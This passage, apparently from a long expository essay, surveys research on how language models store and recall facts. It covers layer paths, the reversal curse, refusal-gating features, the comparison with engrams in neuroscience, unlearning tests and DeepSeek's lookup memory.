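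Hochman and colleagues looked more closely at the first step, in which the model enriches the entity's vector. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they took 2,000 prompts with one-token answers that the model got right. The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts that Meng and colleagues assembled.

The first, *lock*, copies the entity's vectors at one layer into all higher layers, so that the name is not processed further. The lowest layer at which the model still answers correctly is where it has processed the name enough to answer.

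The second, *isolate*, swaps Angela Merkel and Bill Gates in the prompt about her mother tongue. Her vectors pass through selected layers only, and the layers between them receive his. At every stage, the search for these layers takes the longest jump that preserves the answer. It first tries to jump from the input to layer 5, but the model then gives Gates's language, "English". A jump to layer 4 preserves "German". From there, the search can jump to layer 8, after which the name needs no more processing, so the path consists of layers 4 and 8.

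Hochman and colleagues call the resulting path the primary path. To find an alternative, they repeated the search without requiring the path to end where *lock* had shown the answer was already available.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of primary path (counting the input embedding) | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average last layer of primary path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
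| Average length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Failures when only the final state is kept, primary path | 44.5% | 56.05% |
| Failures when only the final state is kept, alternative path | 76.6% | 76.85% |

The paper's title calls the process non-contiguous, which fits Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of the primary paths skip at least one layer, but in Llama only 33.1% do. For most facts, Llama seems to need an unbroken run of early layers.

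The failure rates in the last two rows conflict with a simple reading of the three steps. If the model first completed the entity's vector and then extracted the answer from it, the completed vector should be enough to produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues tested this by keeping Merkel's completed vector in the upper layers and filling all the layers below with vectors for Gates. The model often failed, partly because it had already passed information from unfinished versions of the vector to later words. At least one layer had to do this in 50.1% of Llama's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's. About 15% of all paths needed such a transfer from the first layer, which surprised the researchers because the attribute should not have been available so early.

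Some of these failures could also come from information about Gates that reached the later words from lower layers. The researchers also put Merkel's completed vector into every layer, which leaves no trace of Gates. Llama still failed in 37% of cases and Qwen in 62.65%. But early layers don't normally receive such a vector, so these failures are hard to interpret too.

Hochman and colleagues caution that they may have missed some alternative paths, because a search that always takes the longest jump can miss other combinations of layers. They also note that the model may never use the alternative paths without intervention, and that these paths could be remnants of training.

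The position of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received frozen vectors for the right entity instead of vectors for someone else, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, while their length changed little. The number of layers a path needs is therefore a more robust finding than where those layers are. That number still depends on which entity is used for comparison. Gates, like Merkel, is a famous person with a native language, so a layer that only encodes those facts about Merkel could drop out of the path.

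### What the steps explain

Tracing the steps can explain why a model gives one answer rather than another when knowing where the fact is stored does not. The model says "Seattle" rather than "1962" because of what happens after the MLP layers have processed the name. The relation then reaches the final position and either guides the extraction or adds its own support. A study that compares "Seattle" only with other cities misses this. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the well-known analysis of the sentence about John and Mary, which explains why the model says "Mary" rather than "John" but not why it says a name at all.

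The process can also explain a correct answer that the model may never have stored as a fact. A model that links Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin can name the capital of the state containing Dallas without storing that combination separately. Searching the weights for where this fact is stored would then be a mistake, although the shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a model can have both the two-step route and a direct one.

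Some errors also become easier to understand. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo's vector for the actor Barry Sobel evoked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", apparently because the model had confused him with the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. If it then gave a wrong answer about the actor, the error would come from misrecognising the name, and the stored facts about both men might be correct. Chughtai and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for models that can recall that A is B but not that B is A. The route they found runs from A's name to an output of B, and training on "A is B" would not build a route in the other direction. They call this evidence indirect.

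Still, every step relies on weights. The sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin explains the answer only because the model has learned both links, and explaining why it links Dallas to Texas requires looking at the weights and training. The steps also don't explain why a model answers instead of declining, which seems to involve separate circuits.

### Does redundancy refute localisation?

Hochman and colleagues conclude that it is simplistic and misleading to say that models store facts in specific MLP layers. Their results do count against the idea that each fact is stored in a single place, since a model that stored the fact about Merkel in only one layer should not be able to recall it without that layer. The paths are also partly interchangeable, in that for about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could join the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative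 one and still get the right answer.

A weaker claim is still defensible: in normal operation, models recall most facts about an entity by processing its name in a limited range of early-to-middle layers. The primary paths support this claim because they usually end in those layers. A second copy of a fact deeper in the network would not make the first copy less local. The claim would be in doubt if the layers needed in normal runs were scattered across the whole network, or if the model switched freely between early and late paths. So far there is no evidence of either.

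It is also unclear what is redundant. The alternative path may pass through weights that store Merkel's language a second time. Or it may only let the model recognise Merkel, and an attention head that links her name to "German" then supplies the answer. The model would then have two ways of recognising her but only one stored link to her language. Geva and colleagues found heads with such links in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Hochman and colleagues intervened only on the entity's vectors, which cannot separate the two possibilities. Disabling the heads that link her name to "German" while the model uses the alternative path would be a more direct test.

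## Why does a model sometimes fail to say what it has stored?

Most of the experiments described so far used prompts that the model completed correctly, so they show what successful recall depends on, but not why a model may fail to produce a fact that it evidently learned in training. The weights may link the parts of the fact in only one direction, the question may lack the cue needed to retrieve it, or a separate mechanism may make the model decline to answer. How the model was trained affects all three.

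### Facts that run one way

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one group of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and in another it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, which gave the model a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed.

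When the description had come first in training, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name had come first, it gave the right description for a name 50.0% of the time and the right name for a description 0% of the time. In that last case, it didn't even make the right name more probable than a random one. GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so the failure comes from what training leaves in the weights, not from an inability to recognize that a statement and its reverse are equivalent.

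GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success.

The gap seems smaller in more recent models but has not disappeared. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 got 82.9% of direct questions right and 74% of reverse ones. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute the problem to Zipf's law, under which a few items account for most mentions and most items are rare. Even a huge body of text may therefore state a rare fact in only one order. They reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text, with names left intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models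 via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50% by changing only the data used for fine-tuning, so the curse is not a fixed limit of models that predict text from left to right.

Such remedies might give a model one record of the fact that works in both directions, or add a second record. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence for a second record. They trained models to fill in hidden words, so a model sometimes had to predict A from B even though every sentence put A first. On invented celebrities, accuracy on reverse questions rose to 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for a Gemma model. When training never required the model to predict A, accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets of facts they tested this way.

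Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the activations behind the forward answer were far from those behind the reverse answer. In Gemma, a simple classifier couldn't tell a fact and its reverse apart from two unrelated facts. This is weaker evidence, because the two activations have to produce different words even if they draw on the same record. The researchers also note that their classifier could have missed a more complex relationship.

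On this account, the reversal curse occurs because the weights link A to B but not B to A. Calderon and colleagues instead argue that the model has the fact but fails to retrieve it. Their evidence is that, in a multiple-choice test, models recognised the right answer to a reverse question as readily as the answer to a direct one. But a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so a model that links Oasis to the Boardwalk club can use that link to choose Oasis from a list of bands, even if it has no link from the club to the band. The two views differ mainly over whether a fact counts as stored when the weights link its parts in only one direction.

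Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but could not recall directly, and it helped most with reverse questions and obscure facts. If a model lacks the reverse link it needs to recall a band, it may still be able to find the answer by listing likely bands and then checking each one.

### Memorised but not extractable

Sometimes a model can complete a sentence from its training text but can't answer a simple question about the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, produced this failure under controlled conditions. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about one half of the people, such as "Which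 company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had therefore seen every fact and every type of question, but no questions about the people in the test.

| Training text for each person | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order of sentences | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
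| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography, with the questions about half the people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

The model that saw one biography per person memorised the text almost perfectly but failed to answer the questions. A model more than five times as large, which went through the biographies 1,350 times, also failed.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained classifiers to predict each person's attributes from the model's activations at several points in the biography. When the model had been trained on a single wording, the employer classifier was right about 2% of the time, close to chance, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. When the model had been trained on varied and shuffled biographies, the classifier was almost always right from the first point they tested, before the text had mentioned any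 attribute.

The first model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta". A question that mentions only Anya's name doesn't include those details. The birth date was a partial exception, with 33% accuracy, because it always came straight after the name.

The model gives Anya's employer when it continues her biography but not when someone asks, because the cue is different. A model trained on varied biographies learns the same facts but can also answer the question, because it was trained differently. Recall also depends on how training presents other facts. When only some people had varied biographies, the model became much better at answering questions about the people whose biographies were not varied, too.

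Access to stored facts is sometimes easy to improve. Huang and colleagues needed only a few examples to train attention to use a fixed store of facts, but they had built that store to respond to a person and a relation. In the model trained on one biography per person, the name alone did not retrieve most facts, and none of the fine-tuning that Allen-Zhu and Li tried fixed this.

In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model may give a person's full birth date but fail when asked only for the year. When the training biographies always put the employer before its city, the model could answer "which company and where" but struggled with "where and which company". In both cases the first part of the answer seems to cue the rest. The model could almost never identify a person from their attributes unless the training text gave the attributes before the name, which reproduces the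 reversal curse in models trained from scratch.

These are small models and artificial facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defends the use of such biographies, arguing that models trained on them store and use facts much as large models do. But texts on the internet describe famous people in many different ways, so the failure should mainly affect facts that appear in only a few texts. Consistent with this, Calderon and colleagues found that leading models encoded almost as many obscure facts as popular ones, but that the gap in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points.

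### Answering or declining

A model can also decline to give a fact it could retrieve, or answer when it has nothing to retrieve. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), asking Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features in the middle layers that were active almost exclusively for known entities, and others that were active almost exclusively for unknown ones. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated a "known" feature, while the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine" activated an "unknown" one.

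They then strengthened these features while the model processed a question. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist, although overall this feature reduced refusals only slightly. The weights didn't change, so the model still had whatever it had stored about the famous player. It declined because strengthening the "unknown" feature affected a mechanism that controls whether it answers.

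This gate seems to affect retrieval as well as the decision to answer. The attention heads that extract attributes normally attend more to the names of known entities, but they did so less when the "unknown" feature was strengthened. A model that declines to answer may therefore never have retrieved the fact. The interventions were very strong, around twice the size of the activations they changed, but random features of the same strength served as a control. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

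Lindsey and colleagues found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model named basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, but when asked about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, it apologised instead of naming a sport. (When the prompt wasn't formatted as a conversation, it guessed that Batkin plays pickleball.) When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

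Contrary to expectation, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most of the effects required unusually strong interventions. Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this circuit misfires when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the requested fact. Recognising the name suppresses the default refusal, and the model then invents a plausible answer. In one such case, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer. For a less well-known researcher, it had declined without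 any intervention.

The gate explains why the model named a paper rather than declining to answer. Stored associations probably explain why it named that paper rather than one from an unrelated field, because Karpathy is known for deep learning and the paper is among the best known on that subject.

### Recognising without producing

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked when models in training could produce an answer and when they could judge one. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, each in ten wordings. The models consistently learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the right one. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and then levelled off.

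Davidson and colleagues also changed the answer to a factual question and trained the models on the new answer. The models then produced only the new answer but accepted both as correct. The old association evidently survived, much as old answers can resurface after model editing. A model's failure to produce a fact is therefore weak evidence that its weights no longer store it.

Larger commercial models showed a similar gap. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time, for an average of 84%. Judging is easier partly because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. But even if the model judged perfectly on the games whose scores it could produce, it would have to be right about 68% of the time on the rest to average 84%, rather than the 50% expected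 from guessing. So it seems to have some information about scores it can't produce, unless it rejected many of the wrong scores just because they looked implausible.

A model can sometimes correctly judge an answer it fails to produce, because a question that proposes an answer contains both halves of the fact. The strength of the stored association also matters, since a weak association may not make the right answer more likely than every alternative but may be enough for a correct yes-or-no judgement.

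### How size and frequency affect recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for a general law behind failures of recall. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether each reference was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models that use all their weights for every token, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

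$P$ is the number of weights in billions, and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in training data. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion weights, the formula predicts a quality of 0.58 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but only 0.15 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Making a model ten times as large raises the predicted quality as much as multiplying the number of works by about 1,600.

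The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality ($R^2 = 0.599$). Model size alone accounts for 42.1%, and topic frequency adds 17.8 percentage points. Smith and colleagues explain the pattern through superposition. They propose that frequent facts leave a stronger signal in the weights and that larger models have less interference from other facts. If they are right, quality differs because some associations are stored more strongly than others, depending on training history and the room available in the weights. But they only observed existing models, and they acknowledge that their data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

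The largest models recalled more obscure papers, while the smallest mostly produced imitations of references. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book with different years. Models of equal size sometimes differed in quality by as much as 0.23, which neither size nor frequency can explain.

The law also can't distinguish a fact a model never stored from one it can't retrieve. It tells us little about models declining to answer, because the prompt required ten references and allowed no commentary. It explains why a model does better on climate change than on rural school dropout, but not why it invents one reference rather than another.

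### Are the gates stored too?

A defender of storage accounts could reply that the gates are also in the weights. Training produces the default tendency to decline, just as it produces the link between Michael Jordan and basketball. Ferrando and colleagues found direct evidence for this when they changed Gemma's weights so that no layer could add the "unknown" feature, and the model declined far less often. A fuller storage account could therefore include a model's facts, the cues that retrieve them and the conditions under which it answers.

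If a model always picks the most probable token, its weights and the prompt together determine its answer. Training history affects the answer only through the weights, because two models with identical weights would give identical answers to the same prompt, however they were trained. An account that also covers the weights that control declining can explain why one model declines more often than another that has learned the same facts, because those weights differ between the two models.

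However, the reply uses "stored" too broadly. A tendency to decline to answer is not something the model recalls. Ferrando and colleagues also did not locate that tendency in a particular place, since they changed every matrix that adds to the model's internal vectors. If everything the weights do counts as stored, then storage is no more specific an explanation of recall than of grammar.

Counting the gate as another stored item also can't alone explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku names Jordan's sport but apologises about Batkin, because the gate is in its weights both times. The explanation has to include how the names differ and how the model processes each one.

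The fuller account is most convincing when it specifies which cue retrieves a fact. In the experiments with biographies, models generally answered more questions correctly if classifiers could read a person's attributes soon after the name. Checking whether Anya's name alone brought up her employer would have been a much better way to predict whether a model could answer a question about her than checking whether it had memorised the employer.

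## How good is the comparison with brain traces and written records?

People explained memory as storage long before anyone could look inside a working brain. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates imagines a block of wax in the soul. Perceptions and thoughts leave imprints in it, like those of a signet ring, and a person remembers something for as long as its imprint lasts. Socrates later compares the mind to an aviary. Someone who has caught and caged birds possesses all of them, but may have none in hand and may grab the wrong one. Unlike the wax, the aviary allows for a person failing to recall something that is still stored.

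### The search for the engram

The German zoologist Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" in 1904. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* quotes his definition as "enduring though primarily latent modifications" that a stimulus leaves in living tissue. *Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research* lists the four parts of Semon's concept: an engram persists, a suitable cue can reawaken it, its content matches what the animal experienced, and it may lie dormant between the experience and its recall. Dormancy distinguishes an engram from the brain's ongoing activity, much as a language model's weights differ from its activations.

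The American psychologist Karl Lashley began looking for engrams in the 1920s. He trained rats to run mazes and then removed parts of their cerebral cortex. The rats did worse the more tissue he removed, but the location made little difference. In a 1950 review of this work, he joked that the evidence almost forced him to conclude that learning was impossible.

Lashley's results are what one would expect if memories are spread diffusely through the brain, as many researchers concluded, but also if each memory depends on particular cells that are widely scattered. In the second case, removing any one region would destroy some of a memory's cells and spare the rest. Surgery can't select scattered cells, so researchers needed a method that could.

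### What counts as an engram today

Neuroscientists can now label the cells that are active while an animal learns something, using genes that switch on in active neurons. Later they can switch the labelled cells on or off, often with light. They usually look for four things, and *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* gives a similar list:

- Specificity: the cells are a small subset of the total, and a particular memory activates them selectively.
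- Reactivation: cells that were active during learning become active again during recall.
- Sufficiency: activating the cells artificially produces recall without the usual cue.
- Necessity: blocking the cells prevents recall even when the cue is present.

A group at MIT published the best-known test of sufficiency in 2012. The researchers labelled cells in the hippocampus of mice while the mice received electric shocks in one chamber. They then moved the mice to a different chamber, where nothing bad had happened to them, and shone light on the labelled cells for three minutes at a time. The mice froze while the light was on, which is a sign of fear. The light did not make mice freeze if their cells had been labelled during a harmless experience.

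In 2009, a group in Toronto reported an experiment testing whether particular neurons were necessary for a memory. The researchers made some neurons in the amygdala of mice more likely than their neighbours to take part in the memory, then trained the mice to fear a tone. When they killed those neurons after training, the mice largely stopped fearing the tone, though they could still learn to fear it again. Killing a similar number of neurons at random had no such effect.

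Natural recall is more complicated than these experiments suggest. According to *Defective memory engram reactivation underlies impaired fear memory recall*, only about 10–40% of labelled cells become active again, depending on the brain region and the method, though this is well above chance. One explanation it offers is redundancy, which would let an animal recall a memory from only some of the original cues. The share still seems to matter. In an experiment described in *Engram neurons*, a higher rate of reactivation in the amygdala predicted a stronger fear memory.

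Passing these tests also doesn't prove that the cells contain the memory. *The search for a hippocampal engram* gives the example of someone who learns in a phone call to associate their mother with a red sports car. Suppose certain neurons fire at photos of the mother, stimulating them brings her to mind, and after the call they also fire at photos of the car. The neurons represent the mother, but the change that links her to the car may have occurred at an earlier stage of processing. Causal tracing has the same limitation, since restoring a vector can bring back "Seattle" even if the weights that link the tower to the city are in later layers.

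*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* adds that researchers use "necessary" and "sufficient" inconsistently. In *Engrams reconsidered*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that neuroscience has not clearly identified any engrams, despite its success in labelling cells. He thinks researchers have put too little work into a theory of what engrams are and do, and that without one they may not recognise an engram when they find it.

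### Silent engrams

A memory that an animal can't recall may still have a trace. In 2015, the MIT group trained mice to fear a chamber and, just afterwards, gave them a drug that blocks protein production. The next day, the mice showed little fear there, so by the usual behavioural test they had forgotten. But when the researchers stimulated the labelled cells with light, the mice froze about as much as mice that had not received the drug. Neuroscientists call such a trace a silent engram. The group later reported a similar result in mice bred to develop a condition like early Alzheimer's disease.

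In the drugged mice, the labelled cells lacked the strengthened connections that normally follow learning, but they kept their pattern of connections with one another. The researchers suggested that this pattern holds the memory, and that the strengthening lets natural cues retrieve it. But freezing is a crude measure of memory, because the light may have triggered fear without making the mice remember the chamber in any detail.

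Something similar happens in the language models that could complete a person's biography but not answer questions about it. A different prompt is enough to reveal what such a model has stored, without anyone stimulating the network directly.

### An engram in a language model

*In Search of the Engram in LLMs* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the neuroscientists' concept of the engram to study language models. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, turned the four criteria into equations.

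Take one weight matrix, $W_0$ before learning and $W_1$ afterwards. The columns of $X^+$ are the matrix's inputs on the target data, meaning examples that involve the memory. The columns of $X^-$ are its inputs on the reference data, for which nothing should change. The trace $W^+$ then has to meet three conditions as closely as possible:

$$(W_0 + W^+)X^+ \approx W_1X^+, \qquad (W_1 - W^+)X^+ \approx W_0X^+, \qquad W^+X^- \approx 0$$

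The three conditions are sufficiency, necessity and specificity. Sufficiency means that adding the trace to the untrained matrix produces the trained response, and necessity means that subtracting it from the trained matrix restores the untrained response. Reactivation is relevant because all three conditions concern the layer's internal responses, not the model's final answer.

The first two conditions are equivalent, since both can be rearranged as $W^+X^+ \approx (W_1 - W_0)X^+$. Within a single matrix, either both hold or neither does. In mice, by contrast, stimulating cells and silencing them are separate experiments, and one can succeed while the other fails. One condition could also hold without the other in the whole network, where the layers interact, so both need testing there.

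Kwon and colleagues simplify the problem by treating the untrained matrix as zero. The solution is then

$$W^+ = W\,S^+\,(S^+ + S^-)^\dagger$$

where $W$ is the trained matrix, $S^+ = X^+X^{+\top}$ and $S^- = X^-X^{-\top}$ summarise the directions that the two sets of inputs occupy, and $\dagger$ is a form of matrix division that also works when there is no ordinary inverse. Roughly, the formula keeps the part of the matrix that responds to directions typical of the target data and discards the part that responds to the rest.

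The four-number associative memory described earlier shows how this works. It stored one fact under the key (0.6, 0.8) and another under (0.8, −0.6). With the first key as the target data and the second as the reference data, $S^+ + S^-$ is the identity matrix, and the trace is

$$W^+ = \begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 0.2\\-0.2 & 1.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

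Subtracting the first fact's contribution from the matrix removes that fact and leaves the second intact, even though every weight held part of both.

But the result depends on how the investigator divides the data. If the first key also occurs once in the reference data, the trace is half as large. If the target is (1, 0) and the reference is (0, 1), the trace is the first column of the matrix, which blends the two facts. The formula returns a "trace" for any division, even one that doesn't match anything the network learned as a unit. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply both the target and the reference data. Neuroscientists also choose which experience to study, but the animal's brain activity determines which cells they label.

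### What the formula removes

Kwon and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model that had learned facts about invented authors. They tried to remove a tenth of this material. They measured exact memorisation on a scale where 1 matches the model before removal and 0 matches a model that never saw the material. Their method scored 0.028, while the best method that gradually retrains the model scored 0.095. Their method took about two minutes, and the retraining methods took tens of minutes or more.

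Overall it scored 0.818, compared with 0.955 for the best retraining method. Its main weakness was privacy (0.645 compared with 0.955), which measures how hard it is to tell from the model's behaviour that it once saw the material. The model rarely repeated the text word for word, but there was still some sign that it had learned it.

The trace was concentrated in three kinds of matrix. The query and key matrices in attention determine which token positions a position draws information from. The gate matrix in an MLP layer controls how active each neuron is. Kwon and colleagues then removed the trace from some kinds of matrix only:

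| Matrices edited | Exact memorisation (lower is better) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.028 | 0.819 |
| Query, key and gate | 0.076 | 0.819 |
| Query and key | 0.554 | 0.510 |
| All except query, key and gate | 0.505 | 0.238 |

They conclude that the memory is in the query, key and gate matrices, and that editing the others fails completely. The second claim is too strong, because editing the others roughly halved exact memorisation, which is slightly better than editing the query and key matrices alone. The low overall score for editing the others comes mostly from privacy. The method also makes stronger edits to matrices where the trace is larger relative to the matrix, so the comparison probably favoured the three kinds where the trace was largest.

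Causal tracing had pointed to the MLP layers in the middle of GPT models. The two results are partly compatible, because the gate is part of the MLP layer and tracing restores a whole layer's output, so it can't distinguish between the matrices inside. They may also reflect different aspects of recall. Query, key and gate matrices help determine what a model retrieves, while other matrices write the result into the vector. If so, removing the trace may have disabled the cue and left much of the content in place, as in a mouse with a silent engram, but Kwon and colleagues did not test this.

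Their trace also differs from an engram in Semon's sense, which is a change that experience leaves behind. When they applied the formula to the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights, exact memorisation was 0.617 and the overall score fell to 0.446. They attribute this to errors that build up because editing one layer alters the inputs of the next. They accept that their method identifies a part of the trained network with a certain function and doesn't reconstruct what learning changed. In the language model, they only removed the trace and didn't add it to a model that lacked it, so the evidence there concerns whether the trace is necessary and specific, not whether it is sufficient.

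### Erased or only inaccessible?

When a model no longer gives an answer, the fact may be gone from its weights or may only be harder to retrieve. One test is to train the model further on data that doesn't contain the fact. If the old answer returns, at least part of the fact must have survived.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models in which they knew where the facts were stored. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. In most of the network, text about each group could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the weights. They then tried several "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove knowledge from a model.

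A method's targeting score is how often it changed a weight from the right set more than a weight from outside it. Some versions of the score also took the direction of the change into account. Chance is 0.5. For e-mail addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method that was told which weights to change scored 0.915. Yet the existing method suppressed the addresses almost as well as the simple one.

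The difference became clearer after further training on other people's details. Models treated with two of the existing methods again produced many of the e-mail addresses they had supposedly lost, while those treated with the informed method produced the fewest. E-mail addresses are fairly predictable, so the models could have guessed some of them, but guessing alone wouldn't explain why the methods differed so much. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method prevented leaks as well as the informed one did.

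Location seems to matter more for removing a fact than for overriding it. ROME could make a model give a new answer by editing almost any layer, regardless of where the old fact was stored. But changing the weights that hold the old fact helps prevent it from returning.

Another test is to teach the lost material again and see how long relearning takes. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory this way, by how much time he saved in relearning lists he could no longer recite. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied a similar test to a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. During training, they steered knowledge of biology into one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer, then set these parts to zero.

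The model whose biology parts the researchers had set to zero needed 350 steps of further training to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model, and so did a model trained without articles on biology and closely related subjects. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard unlearning method needed only 50 steps, so it evidently still contained much of what it seemed to have lost. Relearning gave no sign that anything useful had survived in the first model, though the experiment measured how well small models predict biology text in general, not whether they recall particular facts.

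If an old answer comes back, it was not fully erased, but a failure to recover it is weaker evidence of erasure, because the researchers may only have failed to find the right cue. Comparing the model with one that never learned the material helps, because it shows how well the model should do if nothing is left.

### One record or several?

A written record has the same content no matter how someone asks for it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether this is true of language models. They asked a 7-billion-weight OLMo model about 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, at 105 points in its training. Each time, they asked about every fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice, and statements to judge as true or false.

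If all formats drew on one record, a model that could retrieve a fact in one format should be able to retrieve it in any other format it had already learned to handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the cases that could test it. A single record that gradually strengthened might still make a fact retrievable later in some formats than in others, if some formats needed a stronger link. But the simplest version of that explanation, in which each fact has a certain strength and each format a certain difficulty, did not fit the data.

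Elhelo and colleagues then looked for attention heads and MLP neurons that supported one fact in one format. In an OLMo model tested on countries' official languages, switching them off reduced accuracy on the fact in that format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

These results show that a model has some parts specific to a combination of fact and format. They don't rule out a shared record as well, because the search was designed to avoid components that mattered to other formats. A shared link between France and Paris could feed several format-specific pathways, and the search would find only the pathways. But if many formats each need their own pathway to use a shared record, that record is less like an entry in a book than the comparison suggests.

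### Memories with a known address

Some recent language models contain a component that does resemble a reference book. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is called Engram but is unrelated to the method of Kwon and colleagues. At two layers of the network, the model looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens in a large table of learned vectors. Only these tokens determine which entries it retrieves. *FactorEngram* (2026) treats this as a defining feature of such memories, in which the network's internal state affects only what happens to an entry after it is retrieved.

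The model calculates two vectors, $k$ and $v$, from the table entry and compares $k$ with $h$, its current vector at that position:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h^\top k}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{contribution} = \alpha v$$

Here $h$ and $k$ are first scaled to a standard size, $d$ is the number of components in each, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When the entry suits the context, $\alpha$ is high and the model uses most of $v$; otherwise $\alpha$ is close to zero. The gate tends to open at the end of familiar names and phrases, such as "Alexander the Great".

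When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off in a trained model with 27 billion weights, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of knowledge, but warn that the model had never been trained to work without it, which could distort the results.

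Another of their results makes the conclusion less certain. They also trained a model of the same size without a table. It scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 50.7% for the model with the table. On PopQA, which also tests factual recall, the scores were 19.2% and 19.4%. The table therefore added little factual knowledge overall. Training may have stored facts in the table that it would otherwise have stored in other weights, or the model may have come to rely on the table to recognise names. In the second case, switching off the table would prevent the model from recalling facts stored elsewhere. The gains were larger in reasoning, where the score on one set of tests rose from 50.9% to 55.9%. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer have to piece together familiar names.

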